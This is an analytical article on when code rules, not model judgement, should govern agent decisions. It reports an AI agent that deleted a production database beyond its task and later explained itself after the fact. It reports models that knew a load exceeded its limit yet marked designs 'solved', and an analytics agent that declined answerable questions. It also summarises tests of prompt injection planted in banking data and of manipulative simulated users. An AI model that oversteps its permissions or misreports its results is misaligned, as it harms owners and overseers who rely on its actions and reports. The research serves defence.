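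Security engineers call the weakness behind such cases the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it for someone who has none. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes settings an agent receive permission only for the task at hand and only while the task lasts. A support tool built this way would get permission to send a reset link for a single account, and only after the owner had proved their identity outside the chat.

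Exposure to deception is a good reason to use a fixed rule, but only if the rule relies on data the attacker can't enter or change. For example, the rule can rely on the address on file, but not on an address someone types into a chat.

### Who must explain the decision, and who pays for it?

Handschuh and colleagues would use rules for any decision that someone must guarantee, audit or explain. But the need to explain a decision is a much stronger reason to use a rule than the need to audit it. An auditor who wants to know what happened can work from a log, and a system can log a model's inputs and answers as easily as a rule's.

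When the airline refuses a customer, she wants a reason. If code refused her, the reason is the condition her booking failed to meet. A model can also give a reason, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning does not always match its internal state. For example, the PocketOS agent's apology lists the principles it had violated and seems insightful. But the agent wrote it after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation, so it is poor evidence of what led to the deletion. Meta, by contrast, could name the failed comparison within five days of discovering the attack.

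A tribunal in British Columbia considered who is answerable for a chatbot's statements in a case involving Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's reply, Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply also linked to a page that excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline's staff turned the application down.

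In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

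Air Canada's chatbot could not pay anyone, and staff decided on the refund by applying the written policy. By the usual description, the airline had taken the decision away from the machine. Yet it had to pay because Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer. A check on tool calls would not have helped, since there was no call to examine. The ruling is not evidence of how often language models err, because nobody established that the chatbot was one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it some weeks before ChatGPT was released.

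To prevent this, a designer has to control the chatbot's wording. In a pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call Model Selects, Rules Write, the model chooses which passage of an approved text answers the question, and code shows that passage word for word. The model could still pick an unsuitable passage, but it could not invent a 90-day period. The chatbot's passages and the website's page must also come from the same text, because a scripted chatbot with an outdated answer would have made the same mistake.

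The ruling leaves a company free to let a model speak or decide, but liable for the result. For a single owner who bears the whole loss, answerability adds little to the calculation of L. It becomes a separate reason to take the decision away from the model when the loss falls on someone who had no control. The rental firms that lost a weekend to the deletion, for example, had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway. Crane blamed both companies. Railway regretted how it had presented its tokens, but pointed out that its system had carried out a properly authenticated request.

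Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of agents. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human at the top to renew its authority. Since an AI agent has no money of its own, the first option works only if a company or an insurer covers the liability. They also warn against the opposite arrangement, a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without real control is included only to take the blame.

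### What if the decision is grave and nobody can write the rule?

A rule needs a condition that someone can write down and data to test it on. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce about three-quarters of the requirements they analysed. The rest concerned tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a procedure, and common sense. A practical test is to give two competent people only the data the code would receive. If they often disagree, either the rule is not yet clear or data are missing. Two clerks with the booking record will agree on whether a ticket is less than 24 hours old, but may well disagree on whether a father's illness counts as a health reason.

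The risk of deception makes this worse. The parts of a decision that are hard to reduce to a rule often depend on free text, which a dishonest customer can make up. Anyone can claim that a father is ill. The airline can ask for a doctor's certificate, which is harder to fake, but then honest customers have to get one.

The conflict is sharpest when a mistake is grave, as when a hospital system decides whether to release an urgent medicine. Giving it to the wrong patient may kill them, which nobody can undo, and the family will want to know who was responsible. These are all reasons not to let the model decide. But no list of conditions captures every patient who needs the medicine, and withholding it may also kill.

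If a wrongful refusal does as much harm as a harmful error, then C equals L, and the condition for preferring the rule becomes r < p − q. With the earlier figures, r is 5% and p − q is 0.9%, so the rule is the worse choice however much is at stake. A large loss is a reason for a strict rule only when a wrongful refusal does much less harm than an error. Releasing the medicine doesn't meet that condition, but deleting a database easily does, because a wrongful refusal wastes only a little time.

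Sometimes a designer can replace the vague requirement with a narrower one that code can test. For the airline's rule against offering compensation unasked, Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is easy to enforce, but it would deny compensation to a customer who writes that the airline owes her something for the delay. That may be tolerable for a $50 certificate, particularly if the system tells her which word to type, but an equally crude rule for the medicine would do serious harm.

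Tomašev and colleagues would divide the task instead. Under what they call contract-first decomposition, a person or an agent may delegate work only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the work must be split further. In the hospital, code could check the prescription against the patient's recorded allergies and the maximum dose. That would leave the question of whether this patient needs this medicine now, which is the hardest part of the original decision and just as serious. They would bring in a person for highly subjective work, but they caution that people who get too many approval requests start approving them out of habit.

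Rules can also limit the damage from a decision that they cannot make. Tomašev and colleagues would cap the value of transactions for agents that have not yet earned trust. An airline could let the model judge whether a father's illness justifies a refund, while code limits refunds on such grounds to $300 per customer and $5,000 a day. Some of the refunds would be wrong, and a persuasive liar would get $300. But the code can enforce these limits without defining illness, and the airline would lose at most $5,000 a day on such refunds even if p is far higher than anyone thought.

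Companies have a reason to skip checks, since checks take time and money and a competitor without them can be faster and cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want checks to be mandatory for whole classes of task, such as financial transactions and the handling of health data. Defining such a class is much easier than defining the right decision within it.

A cap on the dose of the urgent medicine prevents an overdose but doesn't prevent choosing the wrong patient, and the medicine is needed too soon for a 48-hour delay. The hospital then has to find out whether the model or its doctors make fewer fatal mistakes in such cases. Until it knows, it can't use the severity of the harm to determine which of them should decide.

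## How much of a written policy can be enforced in code?

The decision about the urgent medicine is hard to write as code because nobody can list every patient who needs it. Most policies contain a few requirements like that among many plain ones, so how much of a policy code can enforce depends on how many there are of each. In April 2026, Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study that counts both kinds. They reviewed whether agents' safety requirements exist in a form anyone could check, sorted the requirements in three policies one by one, and ran an experiment with and without the resulting checks.

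### Most safety tests for agents state no rule

The review covers 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of tool-using agents that appeared between January 2022 and March 2026. Of these, 49 give the agent no safety requirement. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but is never told that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 state only a goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Together, these two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Seven state requirements that someone could verify from a record of the agent's actions, and the remaining five were unclear.

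A programmer can't code an expectation that nobody has written down, and unwritten expectations can also contradict each other. In one task in CRMArena-Pro, which tests agents for customer-management software, the agent is supposed to refuse, for privacy reasons, to say whether a sales lead is qualified. In another, it is supposed to answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both tasks.

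Hong and colleagues concede that benchmarks show what researchers test, and that a company's internal policies may be much clearer. But the finding explains why they had so little material for the second part.

### Sorting three policies

The researchers chose two of the seven benchmarks with verifiable requirements: the airline policy in τ²-Bench and the policy in CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for cars. The third was MedAgentBench, a test for assistants that work with electronic medical records. It had no safety policy, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write one and added requirements from an automated hazard analysis. No medical expert reviewed the result, so it may not match what a hospital would want.

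They set aside sentences that only give information and requirements that an agent could not fulfil, then asked whether ordinary code could enforce each remaining requirement.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable in code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

The medical policy strongly affects the total. For the two policies that came with their benchmarks, the share is 59 of 69, or 86%.

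The study uses six kinds of check.

| Kind of check | Airline example |
|---|---|
| Validating a call (API validation) | Before a cancellation, code compares the user id in the call with the ticket's owner |
| Fixing the format (schema constraint) | Code rejects any output that is neither a valid call to an airline function nor a message to the customer |
| User confirmation | Code, not the model, asks the customer to confirm a cancellation |
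| Response template | After a cancellation, code displays a prepared summary |
| Order of events (temporal logic) | Code blocks every other function until the customer has authenticated |
| Information flow | Code keeps data about other passengers from reaching the model |

Enforcing an order takes more work because the code has to keep a record of what has happened in the session. Controlling information flow does too, because the code has to label data and follow the labels wherever the data goes. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements needed either, and those 5 were all in the medical policy. Validating calls was enough for 81% of the enforceable requirements in the airline policy, 65% in the car policy and 47% in the medical policy.

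*PolicyGuard* counts 29 of 43 airline requirements as depending on the conversation or a look-up. Ten of the 29 need only a look-up, for example to check whether a ticket is in basic economy. Code that can query the database can therefore settle 24 of the 43, made up of those ten and the 14 that need neither.

The other 19 requirements depend on something said in the conversation. Hong and colleagues can still enforce some of these, because code can request a confirmation itself or require the model to fill in an extra argument. They added such arguments to 6 of the 16 airline functions. They call their 74% a conservative lower bound, because someone may think of more checks. The figure is a fair count of what code can test, but it is too high as a count of what no longer depends on the model, because the model still fills in the extra arguments.

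### The requirements that resisted

The remaining 33 requirements fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as the requirement that the medical assistant stay neutral. Code can print a prewritten neutral sentence but can't tell whether a new one is neutral. Others forbid unsupported statements. For example, the airline bans information that came from neither the customer nor a tool.

A third group of requirements prescribes a procedure. For example, an airline's agent should ask for the customer's details before the trip details when booking a flight. By the time it calls the booking function, it has both, and the call doesn't show which it asked for first. The obstacle is the agent's design more than the requirement. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the agent into stages, so that it can't ask about the trip until the customer stage has finished. Rules that steer the model, as in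 Agent Script, do the same.

The fourth group needs common sense, and it includes the ban on offering compensation unless the customer asks for it. Requiring the customer to type the exact word "compensation" makes the ban enforceable in code but changes the policy. The rule no longer limits what the agent may say, only what it may do, so the agent could still mention a $50 certificate unprompted. Telling customers which word to type also comes very close to offering them compensation.

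An airline could instead have a model judge whether the customer has asked, but that leaves the decision with the model. Or it could drop the condition and send a certificate to every eligible customer whose flight it cancelled. Code can do that from the records alone, but the airline would pay people who would never have asked.

Lawyers call this the difference between rules, whose content is fixed before anyone acts, and standards, whose content is settled when someone judges the conduct. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives an example that contains both, a requirement that a firm disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict was material takes judgement. If a programmer codes the whole requirement as "a disclosure exists and is on time", the check will pass firms that disclosed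 the wrong things.

People also disagree about standards. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators agreed in only 65% to 74% of cases on whether agents in *τ²-Bench* had complied with the policy. Their labels converged only when the criterion was narrowed to outcomes. Some of the apparent difficulty of enforcing a policy in code therefore comes from the policy itself, which people interpret differently.

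### Agents with and without the checks

Hong and colleagues gave every agent the full policy in its prompt. The checks could refuse a call in one condition, and in the other they silently recorded what they would have refused. The first figures in the table are the share of runs in which an unchecked agent broke at least one rule that code could enforce. The p-value is for the change in task success. It is the probability of a difference at least that large if the checks had no effect.

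| Test and model | Tasks | Broke a rule, no checks | Success, no checks | Success, with checks | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% | < 0.01 |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% | < 0.01 |

With the checks switched on, violations fell to zero everywhere (p < 0.01 in every case). The design guaranteed this result, so it can't show that the checks captured what the policy meant. CAR-bench's own policy compliance score, which comes partly from a model acting as judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97 (p < 0.01). That increase is better evidence because the design didn't guarantee it.

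The gains in task success are real for the car assistant but uncertain for the airline. GPT-4o completed 24 airline tasks instead of 18 and GPT-5 completed 35 instead of 34, which could easily be chance. On the medical test, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. The original benchmark lets the agent write its own database requests, and GPT-5 succeeded in 64% of tasks and broke a rule in 39%. Replacing those requests with eight named functions cut violations to 23% before anyone added a check, but success was also lower, at 59%. With checks, success was 67%, which is not significantly higher than the original 64% (p = 0.27).

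The medical test also had 50 tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent. Without checks, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of them with the named functions and in 78% with free requests.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are no longer current, and newer models may show both fewer violations and a smaller gain in task success. If the gain occurs because the agent learns from refusals what it did wrong, an agent that makes fewer mistakes will benefit less. The finding that simple code covers most of the requirements doesn't depend on the model.

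### Who writes the rules?

Hong and colleagues wrote their checks by hand. They left ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements uncoded because these needed facts that a medical expert could list but they could not, such as the right dosage unit for each drug.

A language model can write the code quickly, so most of the effort goes into checking it. In the pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call Model as Author, a model drafts a rule from a sentence of policy, a program tests the draft on cases the model hasn't seen, and a person decides whether to adopt it. They ran this five times on the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt", with six hidden cases. All five runs produced a rule that passed every case, three at the first attempt and two after the model corrected a punctuation error.

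The model repaired faulty drafts much more often when the testing program's error message named the fix. It repaired a draft at the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the message was "expected ';'", and in 10 of 10 when the message named the fix. In a larger set of 36 drafts for 12 policies, messages that named the fix raised the number of repairs that succeeded within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

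A single sentence about 500 francs is easy to turn into code, and Handschuh and colleagues point out that a draft can pass every test and still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover. Asking a second model to review the rules helps only partly. In a pilot with short, plainly stated defects, a model found the one decision that contradicted the stated purpose of a change in 29 of 30 reviews. But in sets of 64 rules, model reviewers noticed a missing rule in only 3 of 10 cases.

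Whole policies are harder to turn into code. *PolicyGuard* used GPT 5.4 to turn the airline policy into a checklist, then compared the two by hand. The checklist is text for a second model to read, not code, but the drafting problem is the same. The checklist stated 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly. It left out the ban on changing cabin class once the customer has flown part of the trip, and it gave some passengers three free bags instead of the policy's four.

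A person reading a checklist may work around such mistakes, but code enforces them as written. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a fairly small open model draft rules for the same airline. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the customer before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every function until the customer was authenticated, including the two that authenticate customers. Another draft required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. Of 79 candidate rules, 37% had structural faults of this sort, and only ten rules survived. A much stronger model made fewer such errors, but 6 of its 91 candidates still relied on an argument that the function doesn't have.

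Code can find these faults without a model. With only the draft and the list of functions, it can detect a rule that blocks the function needed to satisfy it. A well-formed rule can still refuse legitimate work, so Yu and colleagues replay recorded conversations to catch this. One draft from their development tests would have refused 96% of the calls it applied to in tasks that the agent had completed correctly. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the model that had written checking code for the airline received up to 16 of the calls its code had flagged, along with the records behind them, and revised the code once. On new tasks, false alarms fell from 11.3% of correct calls to 1.4%.

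With the surviving rules enforced, the share of the agent's calls changing a booking that broke a reference version of the airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Enforcement didn't guarantee zero violations, because the drafted rules and the reference could differ. The rate without checks is 36.8% under a looser reading of the airline's confirmation rule, which accepts confirmation for a batch of changes.

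*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that no test can settle whether code matches a policy in every case, because the policy itself is ambiguous. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its pipeline numbers the requirements so that a missing one is noticeable, and has a model describe each coded rule in plain words without seeing the original sentence. A large difference between the description and the sentence suggests a bad translation. The pipeline's last test compares the coded policy's verdicts with those of a model judge, but the same model translated the policy, so it may repeat its own misreading. In *LeanGuard* (2026), another system for the airline benchmark, a model drafts the rules and people correct them.

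People should also decide which requirements to code. Rhodes asked four models whether a fixed procedure could settle each of several hundred conditions. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. Among the conditions in a working agent's rules that needed judgement, GPT-4o wrongly called 71% checkable and Claude Opus 29%. GPT-4o made that mistake only 1% of the time on legal texts, so a designer can't assume a constant bias and correct for it. The agent's rules contained only 24 such conditions, and a model supplied the reference labels, so the percentages are rough. This kind of error is still worrying, because when a condition that needs judgement is coded as a simple check, no person gets to judge it.

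### Why narrow agents are easier to cover

In the review by Hong and colleagues, all five benchmarks with general, verifiable rules test agents built for one field. An airline's agent has 16 functions, and a designer can go through them and decide when each is allowed. A general-purpose agent with a command line can run any program on the computer, so there is no such list to go through. Specialising an agent makes it possible to write these rules, but 20 of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents still had none.

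Programmers write instructions for general coding agents in files that the agent reads when it starts. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed these files in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 instructions about what the agent must or must not do. A computer could observe whether the agent complied with 83% of them, because they concern files, commands or network connections. But only 22% of all the instructions could become a rule as written, such as "Never push to main directly". To enforce "Run the full test suite before committing", someone must first find out which command runs the tests in that project, and a ban on updating other software "without approval" depends on what the user has approved that day.

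Zheng and colleagues would let the agent fill in a policy's details by reading the project and writing concrete rules. The operating system then enforces those rules, even when the agent acts through a script. The agent can add restrictions but can't loosen rules that a person loaded before it started. The rules it writes itself are less dependable, since an agent that has misunderstood the project will write the wrong ones.

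Another approach is to have a model write new rules for each request. Yu and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, on simulated banking tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in the data. The attacks succeeded in 46.5% of cases with no defence and in 5.6% with Progent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't name the recipient, so the model had no basis for a rule limiting who could receive the money. Yu and colleagues' own fixed rule, which allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before, stopped every payment to the attacker. It also blocked payment of one legitimate bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill itself.

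## How much reliability is gained when rules run the process?

The checks that Hong and colleagues added could block a tool call, but the model still ran the process. Having code run it instead should help most when the process is long. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 64-step process succeeds about 53% of the time. To complete it without error in 99% of runs, the model could make only about one error per 6,400 steps.

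Moving steps into code leaves fewer steps for the model to get wrong. Suppose code carries out 54 of the 64 steps without error, and the model gets each of the other ten right 99% of the time. The whole process then succeeds about 90% of the time.

### Conversations of up to 96 questions

Handschuh and colleagues tested this on synthetic intake protocols of 4 to 96 questions, with rules that turn the answers into a decision. In one version, a model applied all the rules itself during the conversation. The other version followed the pattern Rules Steer the Model and used a dialogue model and a judge. The researchers fixed the design and the criteria for success before running the tests.

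The hybrid reached the correct decision in all 770 runs. The model used alone was a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it matched the hybrid for a long time. The last column of the table shows the results expected from a constant success rate of 99.3% per question.

| Questions | Model alone, correct decisions | Prediction at 99.3% per question |
|---|---|---|
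| 48 | At least 58 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| 64 | 39 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| 96 | 31 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

A constant error rate per question fits the scores on the two longest protocols but not the near-perfect score at 48 questions. Longer protocols gave the model more questions to get wrong, and it apparently also made more errors per question once the protocol passed a certain length.

Travel planning shows a similar drop. *WorldTravel* (2026) grouped tasks by how many constraints a trip had to satisfy at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced a feasible plan for over 40% of tasks with up to nine constraints, but for only 13.5% of those with ten or eleven. A designer who tests a model on tasks with few constraints can therefore badly overestimate how well it will do on tasks with more.

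Handschuh and colleagues classed 45 of the model's 50 errors at 64 and 96 questions as unsafe. One likely reason is that skipping a question can hide a danger sign but can't reveal one.

The hybrid scored perfectly partly because it runs the same rules that define the correct decision. Its test therefore mainly measured whether the model read each reply correctly, and synthetic replies are probably easier to read than those of real callers. Most of the measurements also come from a single model family.

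In a separate test of telephone triage with 14 simulated callers, the hybrid was at first less accurate than the model alone, with 243 of 280 runs correct against 274. The stored verdicts showed that all the hybrid's errors had one cause, in the judging step. After one correction, it got 278 of 280 runs right, and 199 of 200 with new callers, about the same as the model alone. The rules made errors easier to find and fix here, but they did not make the system more accurate than the model.

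### Small models and complete lists

The gain is larger for weaker models. With its reasoning switched off, the same model made the correct decision in 10 of 30 conversations by itself and in all 30 as part of the hybrid. Handschuh and colleagues also tried six models that can run on an organisation's own computers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). None met the study's criterion alone, but a model with 9 billion parameters was enough for single decisions in the hybrid. The six models come from different families and not all of them reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

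Part of the benefit comes from giving the model a smaller task. An 8-billion-parameter model had to sort messages into 77 kinds of request. When rules made it choose a group first and then a label within that group, accuracy was 6 percentage points higher than with a single prompt containing all 77 labels. Accuracy collapsed when the groups and labels were put together in one prompt, so the model needed separate calls as well as a better-organised list. Rules can also make a small model perform worse, for instance when a check requires exact quotes that the model can't produce.

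Models struggle with complete lists for the same reason they struggle with long conversations. A model that judges each of 100 contracts correctly 99% of the time gets the whole list right in only 37% of attempts. Handschuh and colleagues asked questions about 100 agreements made up of 376 documents. A model alone handled single decisions and four-step chains of reasoning correctly, but it produced none of the six exhaustive lists exactly. A hybrid system, in which a model extracted facts from the documents and rules compiled the lists, got all ten answers right.

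The hybrid still depends on the model's readings. But a loop in code goes through every agreement, and a completeness check returns "unknown" when a reading is missing, so nobody receives an incomplete list that looks complete.

Extraction cost a one-time 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question. If queries to the rules cost almost nothing, the hybrid is cheaper overall from the 37th question on. The model alone ran at a low effort setting, so it might have done better with more time to reason. The sample was also very small, with only six lists.

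### A blueprint for travel plans

Planning a trip leaves far more open than the intake protocols did, whose fixed order suited rules. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Alibaba that puts code in charge of trip planning too. An expert writes the whole workflow as an ordinary program, called the blueprint. When a dinner has to be chosen, for example, the program removes every restaurant already in the plan from the list of candidates and lets the model choose among the rest, so the model can't repeat a restaurant even if it follows instructions badly.

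The main test was TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent searches a database of transport, accommodation, restaurants and attractions and writes an itinerary for three to seven days. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) explains that a plan passes only if it satisfies all 13 constraints. Eight are "commonsense" constraints, such as not repeating a restaurant, and five are "hard", such as keeping to the budget. An early agent based on GPT-4-Turbo passed TravelPlanner only 0.6% of the time, according to *TREK* (2026), a newer travel benchmark.

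Qiu and colleagues compared their agent with ATLAS, a Google system in which specialised agents search, plan and verify. Both used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025.

| Result | ATLAS | Blueprint agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that passed every constraint | 18.00% | 35.56% |
| Plans that passed all commonsense constraints | 31.00% | 54.44% |
| Plans that passed all hard constraints | 42.00% | 38.89% |
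| Commonsense violations | 275 | 11 |
| Hard-constraint violations | 265 | 336 |

The agent improved only on the commonsense constraints, which the blueprint mostly enforces in code. It did slightly worse than ATLAS on the hard constraints, though Qiu and colleagues expect that adding checks for them would close the gap. They highlight a 96% reduction in violations, but this counts only commonsense violations. Across both kinds, violations fell from 540 to 347, a 36% reduction.

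Some of these figures can't be right as described. The paper reports results from 1,000 test tasks, but 35.56% is 64 of the benchmark's 180 validation tasks, and no number of passes out of 1,000 gives that percentage, even averaged over three runs. The 18.00% for ATLAS fits 1,000 tasks and not 180, so the two systems were probably tested on different tasks. The count of 11 violations is harder to explain, because if 54.44% of 180 plans met every commonsense constraint, the other 82 each broke at least one. The count may leave out some types of violation. The near-doubling of the pass rate is therefore only a rough guide, and the comparison of 11 violations with 275 is best ignored.

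A fair comparison also has to give both sides the same knowledge, since a program that contains the benchmark's rules has an advantage over a model that was not given them. For 100 tasks, Qiu and colleagues put the same constraints into the competing agents' prompts. This is the right experiment because it separates knowing a rule from having code enforce it. ATLAS scored 24.50 and the blueprint agent 37.20. But Qiu and colleagues define the score as the average share of constraints satisfied, and the blueprint agent's shares in the main test (93% of commonsense and 50% of hard constraints) would average about 71, so it is unclear what the 37.20 measures.

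Long trips remained difficult even when code ran the process. The blueprint agent's pass rate fell from 52.1% for three-day trips to 24.6% for seven-day trips, while ATLAS's fell from 22.3% to 7.8%. Qiu and colleagues stress that their relative advantage grew with trip length, but the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to 17. The model still has to make more choices on a longer trip, and the hard constraints apply to all of them.

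The advantage also depends on the model and on the competing system. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blueprint agent passed 40% of the time, only 5 points more than ATLAS. With GPT-5.2, it passed 34.10% of the time, against 15.56% for the best simpler agent, but there was no ATLAS result for that model.

All these models are from 2025, and newer results look very different. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) reports a pass rate of 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 50 TravelPlanner tasks, and 16% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The test supplied the necessary travel information and returned messages from the checker, which makes it easier than the one Qiu and colleagues used. Still, the 90% result suggests that a good model with a reliable checker can plan well without anyone specifying each step in advance. Handschuh and colleagues cite an older planning study in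 which feedback from such a checker raised the share of executable plans from about 12% to 82%.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a system can plan a real journey. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of route planning, points out that such benchmarks look up travel times in a table, so a system can pass without computing a route.

Qiu and colleagues also tested their agent in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks such as heating food, it completed 130 of 134 tasks, and the best competing agent completed 128. In ScienceWorld, a set of school-style experiments, it completed 17 of 30 tasks, and the competing agent completed 13. Both agents failed at tasks such as working out how a trait is inherited, because no procedure fixed in advance can account for what the agent will discover.

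At Alibaba, a blueprint also diagnoses servers that run out of memory. The diagnosis requires copying the program's memory, which briefly freezes the program, so the blueprint blocks the copy until the server has stopped receiving users' requests. According to the company's figures, copies made on servers still receiving requests fell from about six a quarter to none. This doesn't show that code had to run the whole process, because a pre-action check on an ordinary agent could have blocked the same command.

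Writing the blueprints took modest effort. Three of them are between 87 and 332 lines of code long. People wrote 53 workflows with a model's help, and over 90% of these passed a basic test within five rounds of revision. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules, which someone had to reconcile before code could enforce them.

### An analytics agent that declines to answer

A wrong sales figure can be harder to notice than a wrong itinerary because it may look normal. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, studied agents that answer business questions by writing queries in SQL, the usual language for databases. If a company defines both gross and net revenue and someone asks for "revenue", a model can write a valid query for either, and the number alone doesn't show which one it used.

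Lee's agent, QueryProof, leaves such choices to rules. Before calling the model, code rejects requests for forbidden actions, declines questions about periods the database doesn't cover, and asks for clarification if a term matches two definitions. A 7-billion-parameter model suggests which measure a phrase refers to and writes the query. Code checks the query before running it and then checks the result, including whether the query applied the filters the definition requires.

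Lee compared this agent with a directly prompted 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on 80 questions about two invented companies. For many of them, the right response was to ask, decline or refuse.

| Kind of question | Number | QueryProof correct | 32-billion model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Ambiguous | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Unanswerable from the data | 16 | 7 | 0 |
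| Affected by a changed database column | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Requesting a forbidden action | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 80 | 43 | 24 |

QueryProof, the smaller model with rules, got 19 more questions right than the larger model and cost 71% less per correct answer, but it got no more of the standard questions right. Its errors were also less harmful. It never gave a wrong number for a question the data could answer, while the larger model did so four times. But QueryProof declined or queried 16 of the 40 answerable questions, and it gave 13 answers where it should have asked or declined.

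The comparison doesn't show that a small model can replace a large one, because, as Lee says, the larger model received neither the company's definitions nor any of the checks. Access to the definitions alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the 7-billion-parameter model got only 24 questions right when it had the definitions but not the rules. Separating the effects would require running the larger model under the same rules. Lee also didn't remove the rules one at a time to see which mattered.

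The 80 questions also came from only ten templates, and when Lee allowed for this, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 12.5 percentage points in the larger model's favour to 56 in QueryProof's. Before the test, Lee removed five phrases from the agent's word list that could only have come from the test questions, but having seen the questions may still have influenced the design. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5-Coder family from 2024, and current models may well ask for clarification more often.

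Attempts to give a learned component more influence did not help. When Lee let the model choose between two possible measures, it answered a few questions that the rules had needlessly queried, but it gave four times as many wrong answers to truly ambiguous ones, so he left that option off. A statistical model that estimated whether an answer was reliable also failed to help. The version that used it to withhold answers or call a larger model got 43 questions right, compared with 45 for the version without it.

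During development, 14 of the 86 answers that passed the checks were wrong. The checks use the same definitions as the rest of the system, so none of them catches a mistake in a definition.

### Calculating a limit and then ignoring it

Handschuh and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Lee all tested systems they had built themselves, mostly on tasks where written rules determine the right outcome and so ought to do better. Yang and Wang (2026) had no rule-run system to promote. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, they tested 12 models without a rule-run system to find out whether a model that can calculate a physical limit will also reject a design that exceeds it.

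One of Yang and Wang's problems concerns a steel beam with a support in the middle. The beam collapses above a certain load. Each problem asks for four quantities, one of which is the bending moment that remains after loading and unloading the beam. If the stated load exceeds the collapse load, that quantity doesn't exist, and the model should report "cannot solve" instead of "solved". Yang and Wang set the loads at known distances above or below the collapse load, so they knew which designs were impossible. In separate questions, they asked only for the limit of a beam or a spinning disk.

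| Model | Impossible beams rejected, of 20 | Valid beams solved, of 20 | Limits calculated precisely enough, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The first three models accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse, although the typical error in calculating a limit was at most 0.014%, so poor arithmetic can't explain the failures. In one case the load was 2.211 times the reference load and the limit was about 1.70 times. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit, but still gave a value for the beam's moment and marked the problem "solved". Software that read only the status would have passed the design on.

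The same models could judge whether a design was feasible when asked only that. On new designs, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible beams and disks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 impossible beams. Neither model rejected a valid design. When Opus 5 had to give full answers about the same 40 impossible designs, it accepted 21 of them, even though its instructions were to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value.

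Better instructions helped, but not reliably. On the original beams, a clearer rule about when to decline raised Opus 5's rejections from 3 to 10 of 20, and a separate status for each quantity raised them to 14. Separate statuses did not help consistently on new designs. Giving Opus 5 a tool to run Python code made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 impossible designs it still accepted, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

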